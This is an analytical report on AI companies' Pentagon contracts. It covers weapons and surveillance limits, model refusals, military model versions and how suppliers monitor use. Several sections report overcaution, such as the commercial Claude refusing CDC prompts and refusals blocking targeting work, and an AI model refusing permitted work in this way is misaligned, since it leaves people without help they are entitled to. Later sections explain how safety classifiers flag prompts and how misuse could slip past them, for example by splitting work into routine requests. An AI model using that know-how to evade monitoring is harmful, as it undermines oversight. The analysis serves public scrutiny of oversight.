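OpenAI's contract refers to cases where policy requires human *control*, but the directive's central requirement is human *judgment*. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. If the Pentagon took that view, the directive would permit the weapon and the contract would not prohibit it. The contract's next sentence even implies that such uses may occur, since it requires testing for "any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems".

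OpenAI relies on its cloud-only deployment to fill the gap. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, which the agreement does not allow. The restriction is an obstacle, because a drone that depends on a distant data centre is slow to react and easy to jam, but it does not rule out autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it picks its own targets after activation, wherever the software runs. A model in a data centre could in principle choose targets for any weapon with a working data link.

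The directive also covers only some uses of language models in war. A model that summarises intelligence or drafts a target list is usually not part of a weapon system, so the directive's tests and approvals may never apply to it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software from detection to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition.

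On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued the update.

Trump gave few details about what should change. The new version of the directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit a broader policy of removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. Those instructions could lead to tighter tests or fewer reviews. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for revising the directive's definitions without replacing them.

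### Does OpenAI's contract fix today's rules?

According to OpenAI, the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the military must keep to today's standards even if the laws change or the Pentagon loosens its own policies. This claim is important because most of OpenAI's restrictions are defined by rules outside the contract.

Tillipman found limited support in the published text for the idea that the contract fixes outside rules as they stood on a certain date. The reference to Directive 3000.09 includes a date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the excerpt lacks the language that would show whether the contract adopts outside rules as of a certain day or as amended over time. If the full contract does fix them, she writes in Washington Technology, OpenAI has a real restriction, which could bind the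 Pentagon even after Congress changed the law.

The date's position weakens the claim further, because it is in the sentence about testing. The sentence that restricts independent direction of weapons refers to law, regulation and policy without a date. The surveillance clause cites the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the Acts' names, and Congress has amended both many times. The clause also refers to "applicable" Pentagon directives, which most naturally means whichever directives apply at the time. On the published wording, OpenAI can fairly argue that the contract fixes a duty to test, but any broader claim depends on text that outsiders have not seen.

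OpenAI's national security lead has said that the company intended "all lawful use" to mean the law at the time of signing, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *All Lawful Use*. A court may consider what the parties intended if the wording is ambiguous, but it would also want to know what the Pentagon intended. The available evidence, though slight, suggests that the Pentagon did not share OpenAI's intention. A State Department official described the contract simply as permitting "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

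Even a well-drafted freeze would be hard to enforce. Tillipman explains that the government interprets the contract first and acts on its interpretation, while the supplier's remedy comes months or years later and is usually money. The Contract Disputes Act at least sets out a procedure for disputes under ordinary federal contracts. It does not cover "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. Under those agreements, a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

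In March, Tillipman could not tell which type of agreement OpenAI had signed. It was probably an other transaction agreement, because the documents The Intercept obtained are the July 2025 prototype agreements, which were of that type, and later amendments to them. OpenAI's right to terminate would depend on the same unpublished terms.

The parties can also change a frozen clause whenever they both agree. OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened the surveillance terms within days. A company that wanted to keep a large customer might later agree to loosen such terms.

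The rewrite of Directive 3000.09 will test OpenAI's claim that the freeze covers the whole directive. If OpenAI is right and Hegseth drops the senior reviews, the Pentagon would still have to follow the 2023 version when it used OpenAI's models in weapons, while the new rules would apply to other companies' models. But the 2023 version doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so freezing it would preserve the tests and approvals without creating the prohibition that OpenAI's public red line describes.

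### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

The published terms leave open whether OpenAI must switch off a classifier when a commander asks. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes. The two conflict if a classifier blocks a lawful request.

The contract's opening sentence can support either side. It makes lawful use subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which favours OpenAI, and to "operational requirements", which a commander would certainly cite during an air campaign. Washington Technology reports that the language that determines which promise prevails is not public. If OpenAI's discretion prevails, the company has more practical control than Anthropic would have had under its written bans, even though Hegseth rejected Anthropic for wanting too much.

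The Jerusalem Post reports that Google's terms require the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, which would resolve the conflict in the Pentagon's favour. In drafts released to The Intercept, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise refusals, but both parties said that the final contract has no such provision.

In NSPM-11, Trump directed agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. He may have had remote shutdowns in mind, but a classifier that blocks a request also prevents a use, and a supplier that updates the classifier has arguably modified the system. If the Pentagon copies the policy word for word into new contracts, OpenAI will have difficulty defending its discretion over its safety stack.

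Civilian agencies may get a similar rule. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, the president appoints the defence secretary, and courts can review what officials do, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute adds that a supplier able to withhold or condition access creates an operational risk even if it does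 not intend sabotage.

Michael declared to the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. Still, flat bans pose a difficulty because somebody has to grant any emergency exception, and under Anthropic's proposal that person would work for the supplier.

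Anthropic answers with two arguments of different strength. One is that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The location example supports this. Congress never voted to let the military map the daily lives of a whole city, but it also never barred it from doing so with purchased data. A rule that permits everything lawful would therefore allow such mapping.

The other argument is that Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it knows about failures that a customer may discover only in use. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He also worried that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which a commander's instructions would not prevent.

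The Pentagon has good replies to the concerns about gaps in the law and the reliability of models. Congress can close any gap in the law, and voters can punish a Congress that does not. A company that closes the gap by contract makes national policy without a vote, and can abandon that policy when its business changes, as Google and OpenAI did with their earlier bans. A company that knows its model has a weakness should disclose it and let the military test the model on military tasks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

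Anthropic's best answer is that declining to sell a product for two purposes is not a veto. The Pentagon could buy from another supplier, as Hegseth himself pointed out, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Tillipman's Washington Technology article supports this view of the law. Contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time, and an agency buying commercial software usually starts from the seller's standard terms. The Pentagon had also used Claude under both limits for about a year before it called them intolerable.

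The offer to leave is less convincing once a war has started. Some classified work still ran on Claude six months after Trump's ban, so the Pentagon could not change supplier at will. This supports Thayer's point about embedded suppliers, but it also counts against the Pentagon, which let itself become dependent on one model while knowing its maker's terms.

The argument for leaving the decision to elected government is also weaker than it looks, because in practice an all-lawful-uses term leaves it to Pentagon officials and their lawyers, who interpret the law in secret and seldom face a challenge in court. Warren, an elected member of Congress, had to write to ask what the contracts contain. Democratic control would require Congress to know the terms and set the important limits, and so far it has done neither.

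On weapons, the two sides may be closer than their public statements suggest. Amodei objected that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. Better models and good tests could overcome that objection, and Directive 3000.09 already requires the tests. But on surveillance, a model that gets better at combining records makes the gap in the law more dangerous, and no test of its accuracy would settle whether the military should use it on Americans. Michael at least thought agreement was possible. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

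If Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed on the wording, it would have bound no other supplier. Tillipman's wider objection to "regulation by contract" is that an agreement binds only the parties who signed it. Once the Pentagon can choose among several models on the same network, the most permissive contract sets the practical limit, because an analyst whose request breaks one supplier's terms can use another supplier's model.

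## Refusals built into the model and military versions

A contract term cannot stop an analyst from typing a forbidden request, but if the model declines, the analyst gets no answer. This does not depend on the company learning of the request, so a refusal can work even on a network the company cannot monitor.

### What a refusal can and cannot catch

Training sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers, including its refusals, so copying the model onto a classified server copies the refusals too. They work without an internet connection or a cleared employee reading the prompts. They also take effect immediately, while a company that sues over a broken contract may wait years.

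A model trained to refuse certain requests tends to refuse them but will not always do so. In its August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that language models can give answers that diverge from their developers' goals. A model may therefore answer a request that its developer trained it to decline, or decline a harmless one.

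The larger problem is that a model works from the text of a request and cannot check its purpose. Most work in a large project consists of ordinary tasks, such as tidying a table, writing code to compare two lists or summarising a report. Legitimate projects involve the same tasks, so a single request may give the model no reason to decline. This can happen even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because large organisations routinely divide work between offices.

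Both of Anthropic's red lines are hard to enforce through the model's refusals. Many narrow requests can add up to mass surveillance, as in the phone-location example, and a model normally has no record of what other users asked. Whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on what happens after the model answers. A request to identify the vehicles in a picture can look the same whether an officer will review the answer or a drone will act on it. Refusals work best when the request openly states a forbidden aim, such as mapping the daily movements of everyone in a city.

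Anthropic does not appear to rely on refusals to enforce its red lines, since the court called its Pentagon usage policy "a purely contractual limit". By contrast, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's tools support national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced". Evans did not say how often the tools refuse such uses. At best, his claim can hold only for requests whose text reveals their purpose.

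### Why military customers want fewer refusals

Developers train consumer models to be cautious with the general public, and some normal military work resembles requests those models should decline. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Refusing is sensible when the user is a stranger, but an officer on a targeting staff may need that help to do the job.

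Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Michael has said he was alarmed to realise how dependent the military was on Claude. According to Fortune (2026), he asked himself what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left American troops at risk.

The best-documented case of refusals hindering government work involves the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the agency used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. The likely reason is that the CDC has to ask about dangerous germs, and a model built for the public has good reason to be cautious about such questions. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The court found no evidence in the record that the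 CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently.

At a hearing on 30 July, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow still used the incident against Anthropic, presenting it as an example of what the Pentagon feared. Judge Rita Lin objected that the CDC had been using the commercial model. Harlow replied that a guardrail had nevertheless blocked a permitted use, and that the same thing could endanger soldiers and civilians in war. Parloff (2026) followed the hearing live for the legal publication Lawfare in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

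Harlow was right that refusals can block legitimate work without warning. But the CDC had trouble because it used a version of the model meant for other customers. That is a reason to make a government version, and it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would sabotage one.

Anthropic already had such a version, Claude Gov. Anthropic says these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and that it built them using feedback from government customers and gave them the same safety testing as its other models. They are also better at handling intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain foreign languages. Claude Gov also has weaker monitoring than the commercial model, so Anthropic loosened more than one technical control while it refused to loosen two contractual ones.

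A model that declines whenever it encounters secret material would be useless to an intelligence analyst, and removing those refusals need not make it more willing to help with mass surveillance. Outsiders cannot tell how precisely Anthropic separated the two kinds of refusal, because "refuse less" describes a general change in behaviour and the company's announcement does not list the requests that Claude Gov still declines.

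OpenAI criticised this approach when it published its own agreement in February. It wrote that other laboratories, which it did not name, had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI said it would not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, though this wording would allow it to remove safeguards it did not consider key.

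### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models that would rarely decline its requests. The outlet cited a contract document, labelled P00003, that it had obtained through its Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document was an updated version of OpenAI's July 2025 prototype agreement. It listed the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among the company's duties, and defined mission models as ones "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

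OpenAI and the government signed a separate form on 6 February indicating that the company had agreed to the contents of P00003. About three weeks later, OpenAI publicly promised not to supply models with their guardrails off.

OpenAI denied agreeing to the phrase. Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

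The government's account changed several times:

- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the same lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
- Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, suggested that the document might have been a draft but said he was not sure what it was. He promised a full explanation of the mistake and then stopped replying.
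- Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.
- A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Bliss's statement is narrower than OpenAI's. Evans said that OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language, while Bliss's statement would be true even if P00003 had contained the phrase and a later version had replaced it.

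OpenAI's account is probably correct, though only the executed contract can settle the question. A flat denial would be a foolish risk if that contract could come out in the same lawsuit and contradict it, and an agency can easily release the wrong file. The signed form is the main difficulty, but it fits OpenAI's account if the parties revised the text before signing and kept the number P00003.

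Even the executed version of P00003 might not show what OpenAI supplies today. The 27 February contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all of its text. OpenAI may have removed the phrase and still agreed to test and refine models until they decline requests less often.

The meaning of the phrase is also uncertain. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That is a natural reading, especially because the released definition made no exception for OpenAI's red lines.

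But a refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so it depends heavily on what people ask. A model used mostly for maintenance records and intelligence summaries could have a very low rate even if it declined every explicit request for mass surveillance. The rate on the Pentagon's "national security problem sets" would be higher if they included such requests, but nobody outside the project knows what they contained.

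OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so the Pentagon sought changes to the model as well as to the written terms. Under an all-lawful-uses term alone, a model could still have declined lawful requests.

Khlaaf also objected to letting companies decide which guardrails apply in war, a decision she sees as a state's obligation. Refusals built into a model are especially open to this objection because they encode a company's judgement in a form that voters and courts cannot read. Publishing the categories of requests that a military model should decline would help, without revealing anything about an operation.

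### Military versions since August 2026

On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to the unclassified GenAI.mil portal. ChatGPT Mil is the custom version that OpenAI promised on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Grok for Government comes from Starshield AI, part of SpaceX. Lopez notes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Gemini model already on the portal was also a special version for the department.

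The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", but the tasks it listed were planning, policy, logistics and administration. Someone familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use the tool to fill in travel forms or respond to contracting opportunities. Joe Larson, OpenAI's head of government business, said the company paired its tools with "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions", but he did not say which requests ChatGPT Mil declines. Grok for Government lets users choose between fast and more deliberate modes and save reusable "playbooks".

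Refusals may matter little in this kind of work. One official complained to Vincent that a job that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, and did not mention refusals.

The versions on classified networks matter more for the red lines, and the public knows even less about them. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". He had pushed to replace Claude, so he had an interest in saying this. His comments also don't show whether users preferred the new models because they refused fewer requests or because they were newer. Suppliers and methods of deployment differ between classified and unclassified systems, so ChatGPT in Maven may not behave like ChatGPT Mil.

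### Influence through the next version

A Claude model does not change after Anthropic delivers it to the military. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but the court found that a deployed model cannot change on its own and that Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon has to install it in place of the old one.

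If Anthropic discovers that Claude Gov helps with something it should decline, it cannot correct the copies already in use. It also cannot quickly fix a refusal that hinders a commander. Changing what OpenAI's model declines takes further training, though the company says it can update the classifiers around the model in the meantime.

By July the government's lawyers had shifted their focus from the risk of interference after delivery to that of something hidden in the next version. Harlow told Lin that the military could take a rifle apart to check it, but could not do the same with a huge and opaque AI model. According to Parloff, Harlow warned that Anthropic might build a "corporate moral judgment" into a later version without disclosing it. Lin asked whether a drone maker could also slip harmful software into a new shipment. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that every leading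 AI company's models are opaque, and that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything instead of arguing openly about limits.

The Pentagon can partly protect itself by testing each new Claude model before approving it. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. This should reveal refusals that affect routine work, but it may miss those that appear only in unusual situations, which arise often in war. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

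The worry is reasonable, but it applies to all suppliers. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A new refusal may also be unintentional, since any retraining can change what a model refuses to do.

With each new version, the company can decide again what the model will refuse. Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of their public release makes these decisions frequent. When ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, OpenAI was already preparing to replace it with GPT-5.6 Terra. The Pentagon wants these upgrades because, as Michael told reporters, the leading model can change every month or even every week.

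The same process gives the customer influence over the company. If officers report that a refusal blocked their work, the developer can train the next version not to refuse, as Anthropic did when it used customers' feedback to build Claude Gov. People are much less likely to complain that a model helped them too readily, so this feedback will tend to reduce refusals over time.

A company that wants to add a refusal has to persuade the Pentagon to accept a stricter model. The Pentagon can test the new version and decide to keep the old one, which keeps working without the company's help. The military will therefore accept the extra refusal only if the new version is much better at other tasks.

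## What a company can see and stop after deployment

Some forbidden requests will get past a model's refusals. To stop them on a copy that the Pentagon has already installed, the company needs four things:

- a record of what users asked and what the model answered
- access to that record, for the company or someone acting for it
- the ability to recognise a breach, which often looks much like permitted work
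- the power to act, for example by blocking a request, suspending an account or withdrawing the model

A complete log is useless to a company that cannot open it, and a company that sees a breach but has no power to act can only complain. The known arrangements differ a good deal:

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI on classified networks | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of use | Risk scores for prompts | Not public | Not public |
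| Access for the company | None | Claimed, through its classifiers and cleared staff | Not public |
| Recognising a breach | Anthropic has nothing to examine | Claimed, with no published results | Filters that Google must help adjust on request |
| Power to act | None over a deployed model | Can update classifiers or end the contract, by its own account | No veto over lawful decisions |

The table leaves out xAI because nobody has published its terms.

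### Claude Gov

Claude Gov has a limited monitoring program that gives prompts a risk score and stores the result. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed that Anthropic cannot read these scores and that the program cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic also cannot view the prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. It is unclear whether anyone at the Pentagon or its contractors reads the scores.

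In Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in Washington, the company adds that it cannot operate or access any classifiers or probes on military systems. (A probe looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity instead of in its text.)

Anthropic had a legal interest in stressing how little it could do after deployment, since the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage its models. The government had strong reason to dispute Anthropic's account but offered no evidence against it. The facts that helped Anthropic in court also mean that it cannot independently check whether the military respects its two red lines.

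After the school strike in Minab, for example, Amodei did not know what part Claude had played, but he still said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, as Manson and Chang reported in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (2026). He reasoned that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

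Amodei could say this without knowing what Claude did, because press reports had already established that officers created the target coordinates. He therefore relied on journalists and a military investigation. If a unit had secretly let software choose and attack targets by itself, he would not have learned of it from Anthropic's own systems.

The same problem affects Amodei's assurance to the Pentagon during the negotiations that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. A purely contractual limit obstructs an operation only if someone on the military side obeys it, and Anthropic would hear about that only if someone complained. His statement could therefore be true if the military never wanted a forbidden use, or if it went ahead with one without telling him.

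A company without a log to check can still ask questions. An Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Michael later cited the question in his memorandum justifying the supply chain risk designation, which now gives other suppliers a reason not to ask. The court noted that the record does not show what prompted the question. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

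The prime contractor may know more than the AI company, since it runs the software around the model. Anthropic's usage policy already applies to the Pentagon through its partners' agreements, so Anthropic could in principle require those partners to report suspected breaches. But few contractors would willingly report their own customer.

### What OpenAI says it can do

OpenAI's arrangement is meant to avoid these problems. The company describes three advantages:

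- Its models run only in the cloud, so every prompt passes through a data centre where software can record and check it. A copy on a drone might work for weeks without any connection.
- OpenAI runs the classifiers itself and can update them when it discovers a new kind of misuse.
- Cleared engineers work with military users, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

OpenAI wrote in February that the deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If the system works as described, OpenAI has far more control over this deployment than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov.

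OpenAI promises independent verification in its description of the deal, but not in the contract clauses it published. Those clauses mention "well-established safety and oversight protocols" but do not specify who oversees what. The contract amendment that The Intercept obtained assigns OpenAI's engineers to help government employees set up and use the system. Engineers can do this customer support well without checking for breaches.

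The amendment's blacked-out "System Oversight" section might answer these questions. Its heading could refer to a right for OpenAI to inspect logs, or to the government's supervision of the system and OpenAI's staff.

There are no public figures on how well the safeguards work. Outsiders don't know how often the classifiers are wrong, how many prompts they have flagged, how many cleared employees OpenAI has in place, or what those employees may read. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of what triggers a classifier would help people evade it. But OpenAI could publish error rates from a test on invented prompts without revealing anything about an operation.

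OpenAI's later statements are more modest than the one in February. In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that embedded staff "will provide oversight" and that it "will incorporate" technical guardrails. The letter came ten weeks after the deal, but the future tense leaves it unclear whether the guardrails were running yet. If OpenAI found a breach, it would "work with the Department to remediate", whereas in February it had mentioned termination.

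In July OpenAI published principles for its national security work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says they also cover the company's existing Pentagon deal. Under the principles, OpenAI's visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. The company also commits not to deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor" can meaningfully oversee their use, but that actor may be a government office.

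In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) stated that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". This need not contradict the February promise, because a company can watch how customers use its product without supervising the government as a whole. But when a classifier flags something and an OpenAI employee concludes that a military unit has crossed a red line, the employee is judging government conduct, and the August statement leaves judgements about whether such conduct is lawful or appropriate to public bodies.

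Google seems to have agreed to less. 9to5Google also reports that it must help adjust its filters on request. If so, even an excellent classifier would stay in place only as long as the customer wanted it.

### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

A model in a data centre can choose targets hours before an attack, so OpenAI's argument that autonomous weapons need edge deployment doesn't cover every case. It does hold for a drone that has to steer itself towards a moving vehicle. But suppose a cloud model reads intelligence reports overnight, picks out 40 probable missile launchers and ranks them. Other software converts the list into coordinates and loads them into cruise missiles, which need no further contact with the data centre. If an officer decides which of the 40 to attack, the system is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. If the coordinates go straight to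 the missiles and the missiles launch, software has selected and attacked the targets without further human action, even though the language model has done the same work as before.

OpenAI might see the request to rank the launchers, but any approval happens later, probably in another company's software, such as Maven. To tell the two cases apart, OpenAI would need to know who approved each target, when, and preferably how long they spent on it. Nothing in the published terms gives it that information.

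This kind of use is realistic. According to Olson, Central Command reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran. Under OpenAI's July principles, targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", but systems that automate large parts of the targeting process get heightened scrutiny.

The principles require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision on every action. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. A weapon that picked its own targets within those limits might therefore be acceptable. The Pentagon's directive also uses the word "appropriate", which the US government has called "a flexible term", as Astral Codex Ten notes.

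In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed OpenAI's red line against directing autonomous weapons. But an employee reviewing a flagged request would have to decide whether a model that only supplied a list was "directing" a weapon.

The cloud restriction is still worth having because it prevents the most direct way to use a model in an autonomous weapon, which is to run it on the weapon itself. The Intercept cites an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones whose software runs on Nvidia chips, so weapons of the kind OpenAI has in mind already exist.

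### An illustration: finding 300 prompts among 30 million

Even when a forbidden prompt looks different from a permitted one, it may be so rare that reviewers struggle to find it. The rates below are invented for illustration because nobody has published real ones.

Suppose military users send 30 million prompts, about eleven weeks of traffic at GenAI.mil's average rate in its first months, and one in 100,000, or 300, is forbidden. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

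- Correct flags: 300 × 0.9 = 270
- False flags: 29,999,700 × 0.005 ≈ 150,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 270 ÷ 150,270 ≈ 0.18%, or about 1 in 557

Reviewing every flag at ten minutes each would take about 25,000 hours. To keep up over those eleven weeks, the company would need nearly 60 full-time reviewers with security clearances. The classifier would also miss 30 forbidden prompts.

This classifier is fairly accurate, since it leaves 99.5% of permitted prompts alone. The false flags pile up because there are about 100,000 permitted prompts for every forbidden one. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would find 27 more breaches and leave the reviewers' workload almost unchanged. Reducing the false flags makes a much bigger difference, as these figures show if the catch rate stays at 90%:

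| Permitted prompts wrongly flagged | False flags | Review time | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 150,000 | 25,000 hours | 1 in 557 |
| 0.05% | 15,000 | 2,500 hours | 1 in 57 |
| 0.005% | 1,500 | 300 hours | 1 in 7 |

Flagging only the prompts with the highest risk scores reduces false flags, but the classifier then misses more breaches. Reducing both kinds of error takes better training data. A classifier trained on civilian traffic may flag ordinary military language about weapons and attacks, so it needs realistic military examples, many of which are secret. This is a good reason for OpenAI to have researchers with security clearances, even if they never catch a breach themselves.

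A more capable model could also read the flags first and pass the most worrying ones to a person. That would save a lot of time if the second model could detect the first one's mistakes. It would not help where the prompt lacks the necessary information, as with the list of missile launchers.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI is more optimistic. In *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, he writes that no safety stack is perfect, but that it does not have to be perfect to prevent *mass* surveillance. A large programme would give the safeguards many chances to catch it. Suppose all 300 forbidden prompts come from one programme, and the classifier has a 1% chance of catching each. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one correct flag is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

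A reviewer could still miss one correct flag among 150,000 false ones. But with the original 90% catch rate, the reviewer could compare the number of flags from each office instead of reading individual prompts. An office that sent 1,000 permitted prompts would normally produce about five false flags, so 275 flags from the same number of prompts would stand out. Claude Gov's stored risk scores might allow the same comparison if they are linked to users and someone with access checks them.

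The argument has two weaknesses. First, the chances of catching each prompt are not independent, because if the prompts look like routine data work, the classifier may miss all of them for the same reason. False flags can also cluster, because an office that tracks terrorists routinely writes prompts that look alarming. Second, surveillance can cover a huge number of people with very few prompts. An analyst could ask a model once for a program that matches phone records to names and addresses, then run it on ten million phones without using the model again, leaving a single coding request in the log.

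All these figures assume that the classifier only flags prompts for later review. If it blocked them, someone who sent 20 permitted prompts a day would have one blocked about every two weeks. Most offices could tolerate that, but a targeting staff in wartime might not. Later review avoids the interruption, but a strike may already have happened by the time anyone reviews the flagged prompt.

### What cleared staff can do with what they learn

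An engineer who sits with a targeting staff may notice things that no classifier can, such as whether officers study each target or just click through the list. The engineer can report a breach but probably cannot stop it, since Altman reportedly told OpenAI's employees that they do not get to make operational decisions about what the Pentagon does with the technology. Exactly what the engineer can do is unclear, because, as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out, it is hard to say without the full contract what humans will be "in the loop" for.

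Secrecy law limits who can receive an engineer's report if it contains classified information. People with clearances sign an agreement to protect such information, and sharing it with someone unauthorised can be a crime. The recipient must have the right clearance and need the information for their work. The engineer could normally tell a cleared manager on the same project, but not an uncleared colleague or a journalist.

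If the report reached cleared executives, they could complain to the Pentagon or try to end the contract, but they could not tell most of their employees, their investors or the public exactly why. The Pentagon could give its own account of the split, and outsiders would have no way to judge who was right. A company that has advertised its red lines may therefore struggle to show that it is defending them.

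The military also controls what embedded company staff see. They work in its buildings with its permission, and a commander can limit a sensitive operation to a small group for ordinary security reasons. This may exclude company staff from the operations most likely to raise questions.

Employees who discover a breach can report it to an inspector general or to Congress, and federal law protects contractors' employees who report illegal conduct this way. That protection is less certain if the use was lawful and violated only the supplier's terms.

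Embedded staff can still help, because many breaches will probably be mistakes by people who don't know the rules, and an engineer may be able to correct them just by talking to those people informally. OpenAI's promise to "remediate" breaches together with the Pentagon suits such cases well. It is much weaker against a deliberate policy, because the officials who approved the use would also help decide on the remedy.

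### Independent audits and tamper-evident logs

One way around these difficulties is to let an outsider with clearance check the records. In the discussion of Barak's post, a critic wanted a more modest check, in which an external party, or at least a large number of employees, would read the full contract. That would settle some of the arguments about what the Pentagon agreed to, but it wouldn't show whether the Pentagon complies.

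OpenAI's August initiative goes further, with plans to test tools over the following year that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind AI-assisted government decisions. The company is also offering oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It argues that "manual oversight of AI use in government cannot scale," and the illustration above supports that.

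The public bodies would keep the evidence and findings, and only authorised government officials would see them. This is a sensible way to protect secrets and could help reviewers find illegal conduct, but it would not tell OpenAI whether anyone had crossed its red lines. Reviewers who check for compliance with the law also have no particular reason to object to a lawful use that breaks a supplier's terms.

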